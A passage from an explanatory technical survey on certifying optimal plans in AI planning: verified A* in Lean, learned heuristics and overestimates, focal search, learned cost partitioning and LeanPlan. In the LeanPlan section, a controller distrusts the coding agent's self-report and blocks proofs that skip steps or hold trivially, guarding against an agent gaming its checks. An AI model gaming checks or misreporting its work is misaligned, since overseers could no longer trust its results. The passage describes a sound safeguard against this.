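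Translating circuits back into planning tasks is more awkward because one circuit step may need several planning actions. A planning state has at most one successor per action, while a circuit state may have exponentially many successors because its inputs can take any combination of values.

### Verifying the planner itself

Instead of certifying each answer, researchers can prove that the planner always gives correct answers. Earlier work had done this for a planner that translates tasks into propositional logic. Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026) did it for heuristic search in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*. They programmed A* in Lean and proved that, with an admissible heuristic, every plan it returns is optimal. They also proved that h-max and pattern databases are admissible, as is any cost partitioning of admissible heuristics that uses no negative costs. *LeanPlan*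 (2026) likewise combines A* with heuristics that have Lean proofs.

The proof for A* follows the one that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968. Their argument needs an open state on an optimal path, and they assumed without proof that A* does not finish with every state on that path before the search ends. This is true, but Lean requires a proof, so Behnke and colleagues added one.

Aristotle, a language model system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs, proved the central lemma about A* after receiving the 1968 paper and the existing code. It also proved several heuristics admissible without further help. It stopped making progress on h-max after seven runs. Behnke and colleagues then split the problem into two claims, that any heuristic satisfying the defining equations of h-max is admissible and that their program's h-max satisfies those equations. Aristotle proved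 both in eight runs. It wrote 2,025 of the project's 10,377 lines.

The verified planner runs, but only on tiny tasks.

| Competition task | Variables | With h-max | Without a heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miconic (lift) s1-0 | 6 | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Miconic (lift) s2-0 | 12 | 11.0 s | 17.5 s |
| Miconic (lift) s3-0 | 18 | stack overflow | stack overflow |
| Movie p01 | 14 | 1,443.4 s | 1,097.4 s |

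Behnke and colleagues wrote the program to make the proof easy. To find the successors of a state, it checks each of the 2ⁿ states of a task with *n* variables to see whether an action leads there. It also sorts the whole open list after every step. They say the program is limited to tasks with 10 to 20 variables, and they plan to make it faster.

Nicodemus gives reasons to expect that verified planners will always lag behind. Advanced planners are hard to formalise, and the formal version tends to be slower. Behnke and colleagues argue for verification because their theorem covers every task the planner solves, not just one answer, and the planner does not have to write a log.

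The two methods also differ in what the recipient of a plan has to trust. Someone who receives a plan with a certificate doesn't need to know who ran the planner, which version they used or whether anyone had tampered with it, because the checker uses only the task, the plan and the certificate. A proof about a planner applies to a plan only if that planner produced it. Nothing in the plan shows whether it came from the verified planner or a modified copy, so the recipient could get a worse plan without noticing. The recipient therefore has to run the verified planner or have some other assurance that the operator did.

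Neither method covers the translation of the original description into STRIPS, for which Behnke and colleagues rely on a modified version of Fast Downward. Users of certificates also have to trust three programs, which they can run themselves: the plan validator, the encoding checker, and VeriPB.

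## What learned heuristics break

A* yields a checkable lower bound only if someone can prove that its heuristic never overestimates. H-max and pattern databases come with such proofs. A neural network trained to estimate costs from examples usually does not, and a single overestimate can make the bound false.

### Why planners learn heuristics

Writing a good heuristic by hand takes expert knowledge, and a pattern database needs more memory than is available once its pattern gets large. A learned heuristic avoids both problems. DeepCubeA, which Forest Agostinelli and colleagues published in 2019, learned to solve Rubik's Cube and other puzzles without example solutions. It gets its training states by scrambling the solved puzzle. For each state, it computes the target

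min over all actions of [c + h(s′)],

where c is the action's cost, s′ is the next state and *h* is the network's own current estimate. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate for the state and this target. The solved state always has the value 0, so accurate values gradually spread outwards from it.

*Beyond Single-Step Updates* (Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg, 2026) lists uses of learned heuristics in chemical synthesis, quantum computing and robotics. The plans found with them are often optimal or close to it, but optimality is not guaranteed. Training with squared error penalises high and low estimates equally, so it does not specifically discourage overestimates. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (Barral, Cappart and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on learning for planning has concentrated on solving larger tasks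 rather than on plan quality.

### One overestimate in a graph of three nodes

Suppose a robot must get from S to G. The direct route has a cost of 3, and the route through A has a cost of 1 + 1 = 2. A learned heuristic correctly estimates the remaining cost at G as 0, but estimates it at A as 5, when the true value is 1.

A* explores S and finds two open states. G has *f* = 3 + 0 = 3, and A has *f* = 1 + 5 = 6, so A* selects G and returns the direct route. The smallest *f* among the open states is 3, the same as the plan's cost, so the planner would report a gap of zero even though the optimal cost is 2.

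The usual proof of the lower bound needs an open state on the optimal path with an *f* value of at most 2, but *f* is 6 at A and 3 at G.

The list of explored states does not reveal the mistake. It contains only S, with *g* = 0, and passes all four of the checker's tests: S is the initial state, the list contains no goal, no step joins two listed states, and both steps out of S have a *g* + *c* + *h* of at least 3. Only the proof that *h* is admissible is missing. A checker could also find the error by testing the transition from A to G, where the estimate falls by 5 although the step costs 1. But A* never explored A, and in a large task most transitions likewise start from states that the search never explored.

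Some overestimates do not make the plan worse. If the estimate at A were 1.9, A would have *f* = 2.9, and A* would explore it before G and find the optimal route. The bound would still be wrong for a while, because 2.9 is more than the optimal cost. Overestimates at states that lie on no optimal path cannot make the plan worse either, but identifying those states requires knowing the optimal paths.

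### Heuristics that are probably admissible

In 2004 Marco Ernandes and Marco Gori proposed "likely-admissible" heuristics, in which each estimate has a probability α of not being too high. Marom and Rosman (2020) explain in *Utilising Uncertainty for Efficient Learning of Likely-Admissible Heuristics* that A* can return a suboptimal plan only if the heuristic overestimates somewhere along an optimal plan. A* therefore returns an optimal plan with a probability of at least αⁿ, where *n* is the length of that plan. With α = 0.99 and a plan of 50 steps, this bound is only 0.61. The bound also assumes that errors at different states are independent, which is doubtful when a single network estimates neighbouring states.

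Ernandes and Gori trained on optimal plans, which often take too much computation to find. Arfaee, Zilles and Holte (2010) instead let the planner solve random tasks within a time limit, trained the heuristic on its plans, and repeated this with the improved heuristic. Because these plans can be longer than necessary, the heuristic learns to overestimate costs, and the errors compound from round to round. Marom and Rosman reduce the problem with a network that also estimates its own uncertainty, so the planner can use a value from the low end of the likely range. They acknowledge that the result is not formally likely-admissible, since their training plans are not all optimal either.

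Many neural heuristics have no formal guarantee. *On the Design of a Heuristic based on Artificial Neural Networks* describes one for the 15-puzzle with which A* "usually finds an optimal solution" or one very close to it. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael used almost the same words in 1968 about their inadmissible map distance. In *Optimal Search with Neural Networks*, Li, Chen and colleagues write of such results that "High probability is not good enough for A*".

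Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, trains a network with a penalty 100 times as heavy for an overestimate as for an underestimate of the same size. To try to remove the overestimates that remain, Sahay then lowers every estimate by a fixed amount δ, based on the network's errors on a set of validation states. In the three-node graph, δ = 4 would correct the estimate at A, but it would also lower every other estimate by 4 (though never below a simple admissible minimum), which makes the heuristic less useful. Sahay proves that the result is admissible if δ is at least the largest overestimate over all states, but concedes that nobody can compute that largest overestimate for a large puzzle.

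Sahay also chooses δ incorrectly. The true distance of a validation state from the goal is unknown, so Sahay uses the number of scrambling moves instead. It calls the resulting δ conservative, but this δ errs towards being too small. Suppose ten moves produce a state that is only six moves from the goal, and the network's estimate is nine. The estimate is three too high, but it adds nothing to δ because it is below ten. The adjusted heuristic can therefore overestimate even on the validation states. Sahay reports no observed violations on three kinds of small puzzle. Even finding no violations in 10,000 random states would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 estimates are too high.

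### A loss that penalises overestimates

In *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) came much closer to admissibility by training networks to reproduce pattern databases for Rubik's Cube. One of these databases ignores the edge pieces and stores the number of turns needed to solve the eight corners from each of their 88,179,840 arrangements. They aimed to replace this 44-megabyte table with a much smaller network.

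The network treats each possible number of turns as a separate class and assigns it a probability p(k). If the table's value is v, the loss for that entry is

−log [sum over k from 1 to v of (k/v)^β · p(k)] − η · log p(v).

The first term rewards probability on the correct value and, to a lesser degree, on lower values, but not on higher ones. A smaller β reduces the penalty for low answers. The second term is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which has a small weight η and pushes the network towards the exact value.

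For example, suppose v = 8 and the network assigns 8 a probability of 0.9. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.105 wherever the network puts the other 0.1. With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the settings for the corner table, the new loss is about 0.014 if the other 0.1 is on 7 and 0.106 if it is on 9.

| Table | Entries | Overestimates per million, ordinary loss | Overestimates per million, new loss | Average estimate: full table | Average estimate: network, new loss | Average estimate: compressed table |
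|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 88,179,840 | 2,000 | 0.3 | 8.76 | 8.76 | 6.84 |
| 6 edges | 42,577,920 | 90,000 | 90 | 7.65 | 6.92 | 6.68 |
| 7 edges | 510,935,040 | 14,000 | 20 | 8.51 | 7.45 | 6.83 |

The last column shows a compressed table, a conventional way to save memory that merges groups of entries and keeps the lowest value in each. It never overestimates, but its estimates are lower on average than those of a network of about the same size. A search using the learned corner heuristic generated fewer than half as many nodes as one using the compressed table.

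Futuhi and Sturtevant report about one overestimate per million entries across their tables. That is roughly right for the corner table and for a fourth table, which stores differences between two others, but the rates for the edge tables are 20 to 90 times higher. They also describe the corner table as learned perfectly, but about 26 of its entries (0.3 per million) are too high, even though its average matches the original to two decimal places.

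### What 26 wrong entries leave open

The full cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so each entry in the corner table covers about 490 billion of them, and the 26 wrong entries cover about 13 trillion. Many of these errors are harmless, because solving the whole cube usually takes more turns than solving its corners. An estimate that is too high for the corners can still be no higher than the number of turns the whole cube needs. But someone would have to prove this for each affected position.

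The error rate is an average over all entries, but Hadar and colleagues point out that a search visits states far from uniformly, since it favours those with low estimates. An overseer checking one plan needs to know whether the optimal path for that task runs through a state with a wrong estimate, and they cannot learn this from the average error rate, however low it is.

When a network approximates a table, it is straightforward to find its overestimates by comparing it with all 88 million entries. In 2008 Mehdi Samadi and colleagues stored the correct values for any overestimated states in a separate list. Li and colleagues instead adjust the network's answer. They add up its probabilities from the lowest value upwards and return the first value at which the total reaches a threshold. They then lower the threshold until the answer is not too high for any entry in the table.

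Correcting the estimate for one state can make the estimates for others less accurate. In one 15-puzzle example, the correct value for a state is 1, but the network gives that value a probability of 1.63 × 10⁻¹⁸ and gives the value 2 a probability of 0.99. A threshold low enough to correct this state also lowers the estimate for another state from the correct value of 9 to 7. With such small margins, the search must run the same network with exactly the same arithmetic as the check.

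These repairs work because a complete table exists and the network only compresses it. DeepCubeA estimates distances for all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions of the Rubik's Cube, and no complete table of those distances is available to check its estimates against.

### How much an overestimate can cost

Futuhi and Sturtevant also prove a limit on the damage. If A* reopens states when it finds cheaper routes to them, and the heuristic is 0 at the goal, then

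U − C* ≤ the largest value of h(v) − h*(v) on an optimal path,

where U is the cost of the plan that A* returns and h*(v) is the true remaining cost from v. The proof adapts the argument from 1968. When A* selects the goal, some state v on the optimal path is open, and A* has already found a cheapest route to it, of cost g*(v). A* preferred the goal, so

U ≤ g*(v) + h(v) = g*(v) + h*(v) + [h(v) − h*(v)] = C* + [h(v) − h*(v)].

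In the three-node graph, the estimate at A is 5 − 1 = 4 too high, and the plan costs 3 − 2 = 1 more than necessary, so the inequality holds with a margin of 3. If the direct route cost 6, G and A would both have *f* = 6, and A* might return the direct route. That plan would cost 6 − 2 = 4 more than necessary, so the two sides of the inequality would be equal.

The theorem does not produce a certificate, because its right-hand side contains the true remaining costs along an optimal path, and anyone who knew those would already know C*. It would be enough to prove that no estimate in the whole task is more than ε too high, since U − ε would then be a lower bound. But this is the same as proving that the heuristic is admissible after lowering every estimate by ε, which is the step Sahay could not complete. The bound would also be weak if ε were large. With ε = 4, the plan of cost 3 gives a lower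 bound of only −1.

### Guarantees about the average task

Another set of results in the same paper concerns how many training tasks are enough for a heuristic's record on them to predict its performance on new ones. For each task, take the largest overestimate on its optimal path, and let H be an upper limit on this number. If the tasks are independent random draws from a fixed distribution, then with high probability

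average over all tasks ≤ average over N sampled tasks + roughly H · √(n/N),

where *n* is the number of states. (The rough term leaves out constants and logarithms.) By the theorem above, the left side is also an upper limit on the average excess cost of the plans.

When H is 10, N has to be about 100 times the number of states to bring the last term down to one move. The corners alone would require nearly nine billion sampled tasks, each with known true costs along an optimal path, which is more work than storing the true cost of every state. Futuhi and Sturtevant also derive bounds for neural networks that depend mainly on the network's depth and width, which helps when the state space is much larger than the network. In an experiment on the corner table, the error shrank roughly as the formula predicts, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

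Even a very good average gives little information about a particular plan. An average excess of 0.01 moves could mean that one plan in a hundred is a move too long, or that one in a thousand is ten moves too long. The guarantee also covers only tasks from the same distribution as the sample.

### One heuristic to guide, another to bound

A planner can use a learned heuristic and still prove a lower bound if it leaves the bound to a different heuristic. Judea Pearl and Jin Kim's focal search, from 1982, works this way. An admissible heuristic *h* supplies the lower bound f_min, the smallest *f* among the open states. The search then considers only the open states with

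f ≤ w · f_min

and lets the other heuristic, which may be a neural network, choose among them. When it selects a goal of cost U, this condition gives U ≤ w · f_min ≤ w · C*.

Suppose the robot in the three-node graph also has an admissible heuristic that is 1 at A and 0 at G. After the search explores S, A has *f* = 2 and G has *f* = 3, so f_min is 2. With *w* = 1.5 the limit is 3, and both states are eligible. The learned heuristic ranks G first, so the search returns the direct route as before, but now with a valid lower bound of 2. The overseer therefore knows that another plan could save at most 1. With *w* = 1.4 the limit is 2.8, which excludes G. The search then has to explore A, regardless of A's learned heuristic value, and finds the optimal route.

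The certificate is the same as for A* with the admissible heuristic, so checking it doesn't require running the neural network or knowing that the planner used one.

Planners for quite different problems use the same division. *Scalable Algorithms with Provable Optimality Bounds for the Multiple Watchman Route Problem* (2026) applies it to routes for several guards, using one heuristic for the bound and another to estimate how much search remains. *Multi Graph Search for High-Dimensional Robot Motion Planning* (2026) uses focal search, guided by an inadmissible heuristic, to explore several parts of a robot's configuration space.

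### Why the certified gap can stay wide

A better guide helps the search find better plans, which lowers U. It doesn't help raise the lower bound, f_min, unless it happens to select the open states with the smallest *f*. The search must explore all of these states to raise f_min, including those the guide ranks poorly, and there may be exponentially many of them.

The corner table for Rubik's Cube never gives an estimate above 11 turns, but the hardest positions need 20. If a learned heuristic immediately found a 20-turn solution to one of these positions, the plan would be optimal, but the table alone would leave a gap of at least 9 turns between the plan's length and the proven lower bound.

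Vu Duc, Le Huu and colleagues (2026) show in *Probabilistic Focal Search* that a low bound can also delay the plan. Focal search cannot accept any goal until the bound, f_min, reaches C*/w. If the optimal cost is 100 and *w* is 1.05, the bound must rise above 95 before the search can accept even an optimal plan it has already generated. Their version follows the guide with probability *p* and otherwise explores a state with the smallest *f*. The guarantee is unchanged, because both choices respect the same limit.

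With *p* = 0.7 and seven values of *w* from 1.05 to 2, the new version of focal search solved 83.6 per cent of sliding-tile puzzles within the time and memory limits, compared with 44.3 per cent for ordinary focal search. For round trips through 50 cities, it solved 96.4 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent. The difference was largest when the required guarantee was tight. At *w* = 1.05, the new version solved 77 of the 100 round trips and ordinary focal search solved 25, while at *w* = 2 both solved all of them. The experiments used simple hand-written rules as guides instead of neural networks, but the proof of the bound applies to any guide.

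Spending more effort on the bound does not always raise it. One task, run with *w* = 1.25, was to sort a stack of 101 pancakes by repeatedly turning over the top part. Ordinary focal search found a plan of cost 117 after exploring 147 states. The new version explored the same number under guidance plus 30 states with the smallest *f*, but f_min stayed at 98 because so many states shared that value. The certified gap was 19 for both, so the optimal cost could be anywhere from 98 to 117.

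Vu Duc and colleagues also tested an anytime version on a routing problem in which a tour has to pass close to enough customers to meet a quota. After each new plan, the program sets *w* to the plan's cost divided by f_min, minus 0.1, so the next plan must have a lower certified ratio. It stops when *w* is 1.05 or less, at which point the best plan found costs at most 1.15 times f_min.

On 234 medium-sized tasks, the new version found at least one plan for 189, compared with 82 for ordinary anytime focal search. It came within 1 per cent of the best known plan on 181 tasks, compared with 34. "Best known" means the lowest-cost plan found by any of the four methods in the experiment, so these figures compare planners with one another. For an individual plan, a checker could confirm the ratio of its cost to f_min.

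## Learned heuristics that keep the guarantee, 2026

Focal search takes its lower bound from an ordinary admissible heuristic, so a better learned guide improves the plan much more than the bound. Two lines of work from 2026 apply machine learning to the bound itself. In one, the learned model makes only choices that cannot cause an overestimate, even if they are bad. In the other, a language model can write any heuristic, but it must also write a proof of admissibility that a computer can check.

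### Splitting costs among abstractions

An abstraction is a simplified version of a task that treats many states as one, as a pattern database does by ignoring every variable outside its pattern. In the lift task, one abstraction might keep the lift's position and passenger A's variables, and another the lift's position and passenger B's. Serving either passenger alone takes four actions, so each abstraction gives an estimate of 4. Taking the higher of the two still gives 4, below the optimal cost of 7. Adding them gives 8, which is too high because both estimates count the lift's moves, and one move can help both passengers.

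Cost partitioning, which Michael Katz and Carmel Domshlak studied in 2010, makes such sums safe. It divides the cost c(a) of each action *a* into non-negative shares, one for each of the *k* abstractions, so that

c₁(a) + c₂(a) + … + cₖ(a) ≤ c(a).

The heuristic computes the distance to the goal in each abstraction, using only that abstraction's shares, and adds up the distances. The sum is admissible because any plan for the full task is also a plan in every abstraction, so its cost in each abstraction's shares is at least that abstraction's distance. Added together, these costs are at most the plan's real cost, so the sum of the distances is too. The argument works for any shares that satisfy the inequality.

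In the lift task, each boarding and departure can go entirely to that passenger's abstraction, leaving only the twelve lift moves to divide.

| Split of the lift moves | Distance for A | Distance for B | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| half to each | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| everything to A | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| moves out of floor 1 to B, moves out of floor 3 to A, half of the rest to each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| moves out of floor 1 to A, moves out of floor 3 to B, half of the rest to each | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |

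The last split proves the optimal cost. To serve A, the lift has to leave floor 0, which costs ½, and later leave floor 1 with A aboard, which costs 1. Boarding and departing add 2. The calculation for B is the same with floors 1 and 3 swapped. The third split gives A and B the wrong moves, and its bound is weak but still valid.

### Cost shares are a dual solution

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Classical Planning*, by Pommerening, Röger and colleagues, explains cost shares using a linear program. The program has one variable for each action, which counts how often a plan uses it, and each abstraction adds its own constraints on these counts. Each abstraction can instead have its own copy of the counts, with a requirement that all the copies agree. Without that requirement, the problem splits into one small shortest-path problem per abstraction. The Lagrange multipliers for the requirement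 are the cost shares. By weak duality, any valid shares give a lower bound on the linear program's minimum, and the best shares give exactly that minimum.

A program can compute the best shares for a state in time polynomial in the size of the abstractions, but A* may evaluate millions of states, and solving a large linear program for each one takes too long. Pommerening and colleagues instead improve the shares step by step. In each round, their program finds a lowest-cost plan in every abstraction, raises that abstraction's shares for the actions in the plan, and then lowers the shares of each action until their total no longer exceeds the action's cost. In their example, which has two abstractions and three actions of cost 1, an even split gives a bound of 2, and the fifth split reaches the optimum of 3. On competition tasks, the method reached at least 90 per cent of the best possible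 value within 200 rounds from most starting points.

A neural network can skip the rounds by predicting good multipliers directly. In *Learning Valid Dual Bounds in Constraint Programming*, Bessa, Dabert and colleagues (2024) did this for constraint programming, a general approach to combinatorial problems. They trained the network to make the bound as tight as possible, and the bound is valid however inaccurate the network's predictions are. *Neural Dual Bounds* (2026) uses a similar method to find the most probable values of many linked random variables. On 11 models of such variables, the network's bounds at the start of a search were tighter than a standard method's in 55 to 100 per cent of queries.

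### A network that predicts the shares

Barral and colleagues brought the idea to planning in June 2026. For each state that A* evaluates, their network gives every action a score for each abstraction. The softmax function then converts an action's scores S₁, …, Sₖ into shares, and abstraction *i* receives

c(a) · exp(Sᵢ) / (exp(S₁) + … + exp(Sₖ)).

These shares are positive and add up to c(a) whatever the scores are. (With floating-point numbers, they may add up to very slightly more, so a strict checker would have to round them down.)

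Suppose the network has nearly learned the best split for the lift. For boardings, departures and moves out of floors 1 and 3, it gives the right abstraction a score of 3 and the other a score of 0, which softmax turns into shares of 0.953 and 0.047. For the remaining moves, it gives both abstractions equal scores. Each abstraction's distance is then 0.5 + 3 × 0.953 = 3.36, so the bound is 6.72. Because plan costs in this task are whole numbers, this proves that every plan needs at least seven actions. If the network got all those scores the wrong way round, the bound would fall to about 1.3, which is still valid but almost useless.

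The network's input describes how each action connects to the variables that each abstraction keeps. Its layers compare actions within each abstraction, then compare each action across abstractions. Barral and colleagues trained a separate network for each of six domains on 25 to 40 small tasks. For each task, they collected up to 500 states by random walks from the initial state, computed the optimal shares for each state by linear programming, and trained the network to reproduce those shares.

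This target is stricter than necessary. In the lift task, any split of the moves out of floor 2 gives the same bound of 7, yet the training penalises the network if its split differs from the one the linear program happened to return. Barral and colleagues suggest adding the value of the bound to the training target.

The experiments used all useful patterns of one or two variables and compared the network with three existing ways to choose the shares. Greedy zero-one partitioning assigns an action's whole cost to a single abstraction. Saturated cost partitioning goes through the abstractions in order, giving each only as much of an action's cost as is needed to keep its distances unchanged and leaving the rest for the next. In the lift task, its basic form gives 4 for whichever passenger comes first and 2 for the other, for a bound of 6.

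| Method for choosing the shares | Tasks solved, of 348 |
|---|---|
| Saturated | 285 |
| Greedy zero-one | 198 |
| Optimal, by linear programming in every state | 157 |
| Learned, four versions | 133 to 137 |

The method that uses the best shares ranks third in tasks solved because computing them takes so long. The network was meant to approximate these shares in less time, but it solved even fewer tasks, although only it had a powerful graphics processor. It guided the search better than greedy zero-one partitioning, exploring fewer states on most of the tasks that both solved. Its results against the other two methods were mixed.

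A faster network would barely shorten the evaluation, since predicting the shares took only 3.42 per cent of the time. The planner spent the rest preparing the network's input and recomputing the distances in every abstraction with the new shares. The network did poorly in Logistics and Miconic, the lift domain. Barral and colleagues attribute this partly to its input leaving out facts that no action can change, such as each passenger's destination. Whenever a learned version and another method solved the same task, their plans had the same cost, as the theory predicts.

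### A language model that chooses the abstractions

Even the best shares give a weak bound if the abstractions leave out something important. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses learning to choose the patterns and computes the shares with saturated cost partitioning. Any set of variables is a valid pattern, so here too a bad choice can weaken the bound but not invalidate it.

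For each domain, the method evolves a Python program that reads a task and returns a list of patterns. The first program puts each goal variable into its own pattern. In each of 100 rounds, the language model Kimi K2.5 receives one of the existing programs, along with some of the best so far, and writes a new version. A planner then uses the new program's patterns to try to solve up to 129 training tasks. A program scores higher if its patterns let the planner solve tasks in less time and with fewer explored states. Testing stops if the program fails on one of the easier tasks, so bad programs take little time to test. Most of the improvement came in the first five rounds, but in six of the seven domains the best program appeared in round 50 or later.

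One of the resulting programs is for Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches and serving them to children, some of whom cannot eat gluten. The program builds patterns that follow a single sandwich from the kitchen to a tray, and others that collect everything at one delivery place. These patterns have up to 64 variables, while the existing methods in the comparison used at most three.

On seven domains with 30 test tasks each, the planner solved 61 tasks with the evolved patterns, 75 with all useful patterns of up to three variables, and 74 with a method that keeps only patterns that improve the bound. The evolved patterns matched or beat all the comparison methods in five domains. The whole deficit comes from Miconic, where the planner solved 4 tasks with the evolved patterns, and 20 and 19 with the two strongest comparison methods. Without Miconic, the totals are 57 for the evolved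 patterns and 55 for each of the other two.

Phung and colleagues also replaced all the non-goal variables in the evolved patterns with random ones, which reduced the total from 61 to 41, so the evolution had found good variables. The evolved patterns usually give lower estimates than the complete set of small ones. However, on 40 tasks that every method solved, the programs produced only 1,230 patterns, compared with 49,157 for the complete set. Having fewer patterns let the planner evaluate most states faster, which often made up for the extra states it had to explore.

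### A heuristic that comes with a proof

The estimate that counts passenger actions and floors to visit in the lift task is a short formula based on knowledge of how lifts work, rather than on an abstraction. *LeanPlan* (October 2026), by Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, describes a planner whose heuristics are formulas of this kind. A language model writes each one as a Lean program, with a proof that Lean can check.

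The model does this once per domain, and the planner reuses the heuristic on every later task. A domain defines the kinds of objects and actions, while a task adds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. The proof has to cover every task in the domain, including tasks much larger than any that the model worked with. It must establish two conditions:

- h(s) = 0 for every goal state *s* that is reachable from the initial state;
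- h(s) ≤ c + h(s′) for every action of cost *c* that leads from a reachable state *s* to a state *s′*.

These are the conditions for a potential, so the heuristic is again a dual solution, this time a program that works for a whole family of tasks. Admissibility then follows from a theorem shared by all domains. The proof is about the same function that A* calls during search, so there is no separate implementation that could differ from the verified one.

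### Assumption checks

Some heuristics are admissible only if a task meets common-sense assumptions that its formal description does not enforce. Suppose a passenger is waiting on the lift's current floor, and a faulty task description lists both floor 2 and floor 3 as the passenger's destination. Three actions (board, move to either floor, depart) are enough, but a formula that counts every destination floor gives 2 + 2 = 4, an overestimate.

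The language model therefore also writes assumption checks, which are quick tests of a task's objects, initial state and goal. The paper calls these tests a "certificate", although they do not check any particular plan. For the lift, the checks require exactly one destination for each passenger in the goal, and at most one starting position for the lift and for each passenger. The proof has to show that the actions preserve any such property it relies on. LeanPlan runs the checks before each search and does not use the heuristic if any check fails.

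The checks found a mistake in the training tasks of the 2023 planning competition. In one task from Floortile, a domain where robots paint floor tiles, the initial state listed a tile as clear even though a robot stood on it, so a second robot could move onto it. The organisers have since corrected the task.

### The agent and the controller

The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, works as a coding agent that can edit files and run programs. It receives the domain's actions translated into Lean, the training tasks, a library of ready-made proofs, and the results of Scorpion, a leading optimal planner based on Fast Downward. It is instructed to write the strongest admissible heuristic it can, and to keep improving the heuristic after it beats Scorpion.

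The agent writes a heuristic, compiles it and runs the planner on training tasks. One of its tools checks reachable states and reports any transition that violates the two conditions. This can expose a false idea before the agent tries to prove it. Lean's error messages then show where a proof is incomplete. The agent decides when to stop, and tried about ten versions of the heuristic per domain on average.

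A separate program, the controller, ignores the agent's own account of its success and examines only the files it leaves behind. The controller

1. rejects them if they contain a new axiom or one of the Lean commands that skip a proof or rely on unverified code;
2. rebuilds the translated domain, the proofs and the planner;
3. confirms that the theorems depend only on Lean's standard axioms;
4. confirms that the assumption checks accept every training task;
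5. runs the planner on the training tasks and compares the results with Scorpion's.

The last two steps prevent easy but useless proofs. If the assumption checks rejected every task, any theorem that relied on them would hold but apply to no tasks. A heuristic that always returns zero is also admissible, but it doesn't guide the search. The controller therefore requires LeanPlan to solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion and to explore fewer states in total on the tasks that both solve.

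### The lift formula for every building

For the lift domain, the agent arrived at the estimate used throughout the earlier examples. In a state *s*, let W be the set of passengers still waiting and R the set of those aboard, leaving out anyone whose arrival is not part of the goal. Let F be the set of floors, other than the lift's current one, where someone in W is waiting or someone in W or R wants to go. The heuristic is

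h(s) = 2|W| + |R| + |F|,

where |W| is the number of passengers in W, and so on. An earlier section showed that this estimate is consistent in the toy building. The proof in LeanPlan extends the argument to any number of floors and passengers. A move can remove only one floor from F, the one where the lift arrives. Boarding and departing happen at the current floor, which F excludes, so they lower only 2|W| + |R|, by exactly one. No action therefore lowers h by more than its cost of 1.

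This theorem gives a lower bound on the cost of every plan without a search, because the initial state is reachable and the value of h there is such a bound. Suppose a building has 100 floors and 500 passengers, the lift starts on a floor that no passenger needs, and each of the other 99 floors is some passenger's origin or destination. Every plan then needs at least 2 × 500 + 99 = 1,099 actions. Given a plan with 1,150 actions, an overseer can validate it, run the assumption checks and evaluate the formula once to confirm that no other plan can save more than 51 actions, or about 4 per cent. The plan can come from any source, including a planner that doesn't use this heuristic.

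### Potentials that untrusted code finds

Some of the other heuristics contain their own small certificates. In Cisterns, one of three domains that Pereira and colleagues invented for their experiments, each action moves one unit of water through a hose, and the goal fixes the final level of some tanks. Suppose three tanks stand in a row, the first has two units too many, and the third has two too few. If the tanks have potentials 2, 1 and 0, the sum of each tank's potential times its excess is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 0 × (−2) = 4. This total must fall to 0, and a transfer between neighbouring tanks changes it by at most 1, so every plan needs at least four transfers.

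The code that searches for good potentials in each Cisterns task has no proof of correctness, so the assumption checks test the potentials it finds against every action in the task. Similarly, for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, LeanPlan tests each finished distance table for the properties that the proof needs and uses zeros instead if the table fails.

### Results on thirteen domains

Pereira and colleagues tested LeanPlan on ten domains from the 2023 competition and on the three new domains, which the language model cannot have seen in public training data. Each domain had 90 test tasks that were hidden from the agent. Every planner had 300 seconds and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion used saturated cost partitioning.

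| | Tasks | LeanPlan | Scorpion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition domains | 900 | 281 | 221 |
| New domains | 270 | 67 | 51 |

The agent produced a heuristic and an accepted proof for each of the thirteen domains. It took about 70 minutes and US$17 per domain on average, not counting the time to run Scorpion for comparison.

Two domains account for three-quarters of the lead. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path and collects spanners that each tighten a single nut. LeanPlan's heuristic detects when too few spanners remain, and LeanPlan solved 72 tasks to Scorpion's 30. In Qubit Routing, which involves arranging the bits of a quantum computer, it solved 22 to Scorpion's 7. Scorpion solved more tasks than LeanPlan in five domains, including Miconic, where it solved 40 to LeanPlan's 37. LeanPlan did especially well on large tasks. Of the 595 competition tasks with more objects than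 any training task in their domain, it solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13.

LeanPlan's verified search itself is nearly as effective as Scorpion's. When neither planner had a useful heuristic, LeanPlan solved 162 tasks and Scorpion 166, though LeanPlan's search took about 1.5 times as long on the competition tasks that both solved. LeanPlan combines this fast search with a proof similar to that of the verified planner by Behnke and colleagues, which could handle only tiny tasks.

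The assumption checks rejected 3 of the 1,170 test tasks, all in Cisterns. Scorpion solved one of them. The agent had only 20 training tasks for this domain, and Pereira and colleagues suggest that a more varied set might have produced a heuristic that also covers the rejected tasks.

### What the proofs leave out

LeanPlan accepts only tasks in which every action costs 1, and it cannot prove that a task has no plan. Its heuristics return whole numbers, so 2⁴⁰ stands for infinity, and the search discards any state whose estimate is that high. A discarded state might still lead to a plan that costs 2⁴⁰ or more, so when the search runs out of states, LeanPlan reports only that it found no plan. The theorem guarantees that a returned plan is optimal if it costs less than 2⁴⁰.

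The experiments used one language model, with one run per domain. They don't show how often another run would succeed, or whether a weaker model could write the proofs.

A user also has to trust Lean's kernel (the small program that checks proofs), Lean's compiler and runtime system, LeanPlan's parser for task files, and the Lean definitions of PDDL's meaning, none of which the proofs cover.

### Comparing the approaches

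The three experiments used different tasks and time limits, so the methods cannot be ranked by their totals. Each method can be compared with the strongest baseline in its own experiment, which in all three cases used saturated cost partitioning.

| | Barral and colleagues | Phung and colleagues | *LeanPlan* |
|---|---|---|---|
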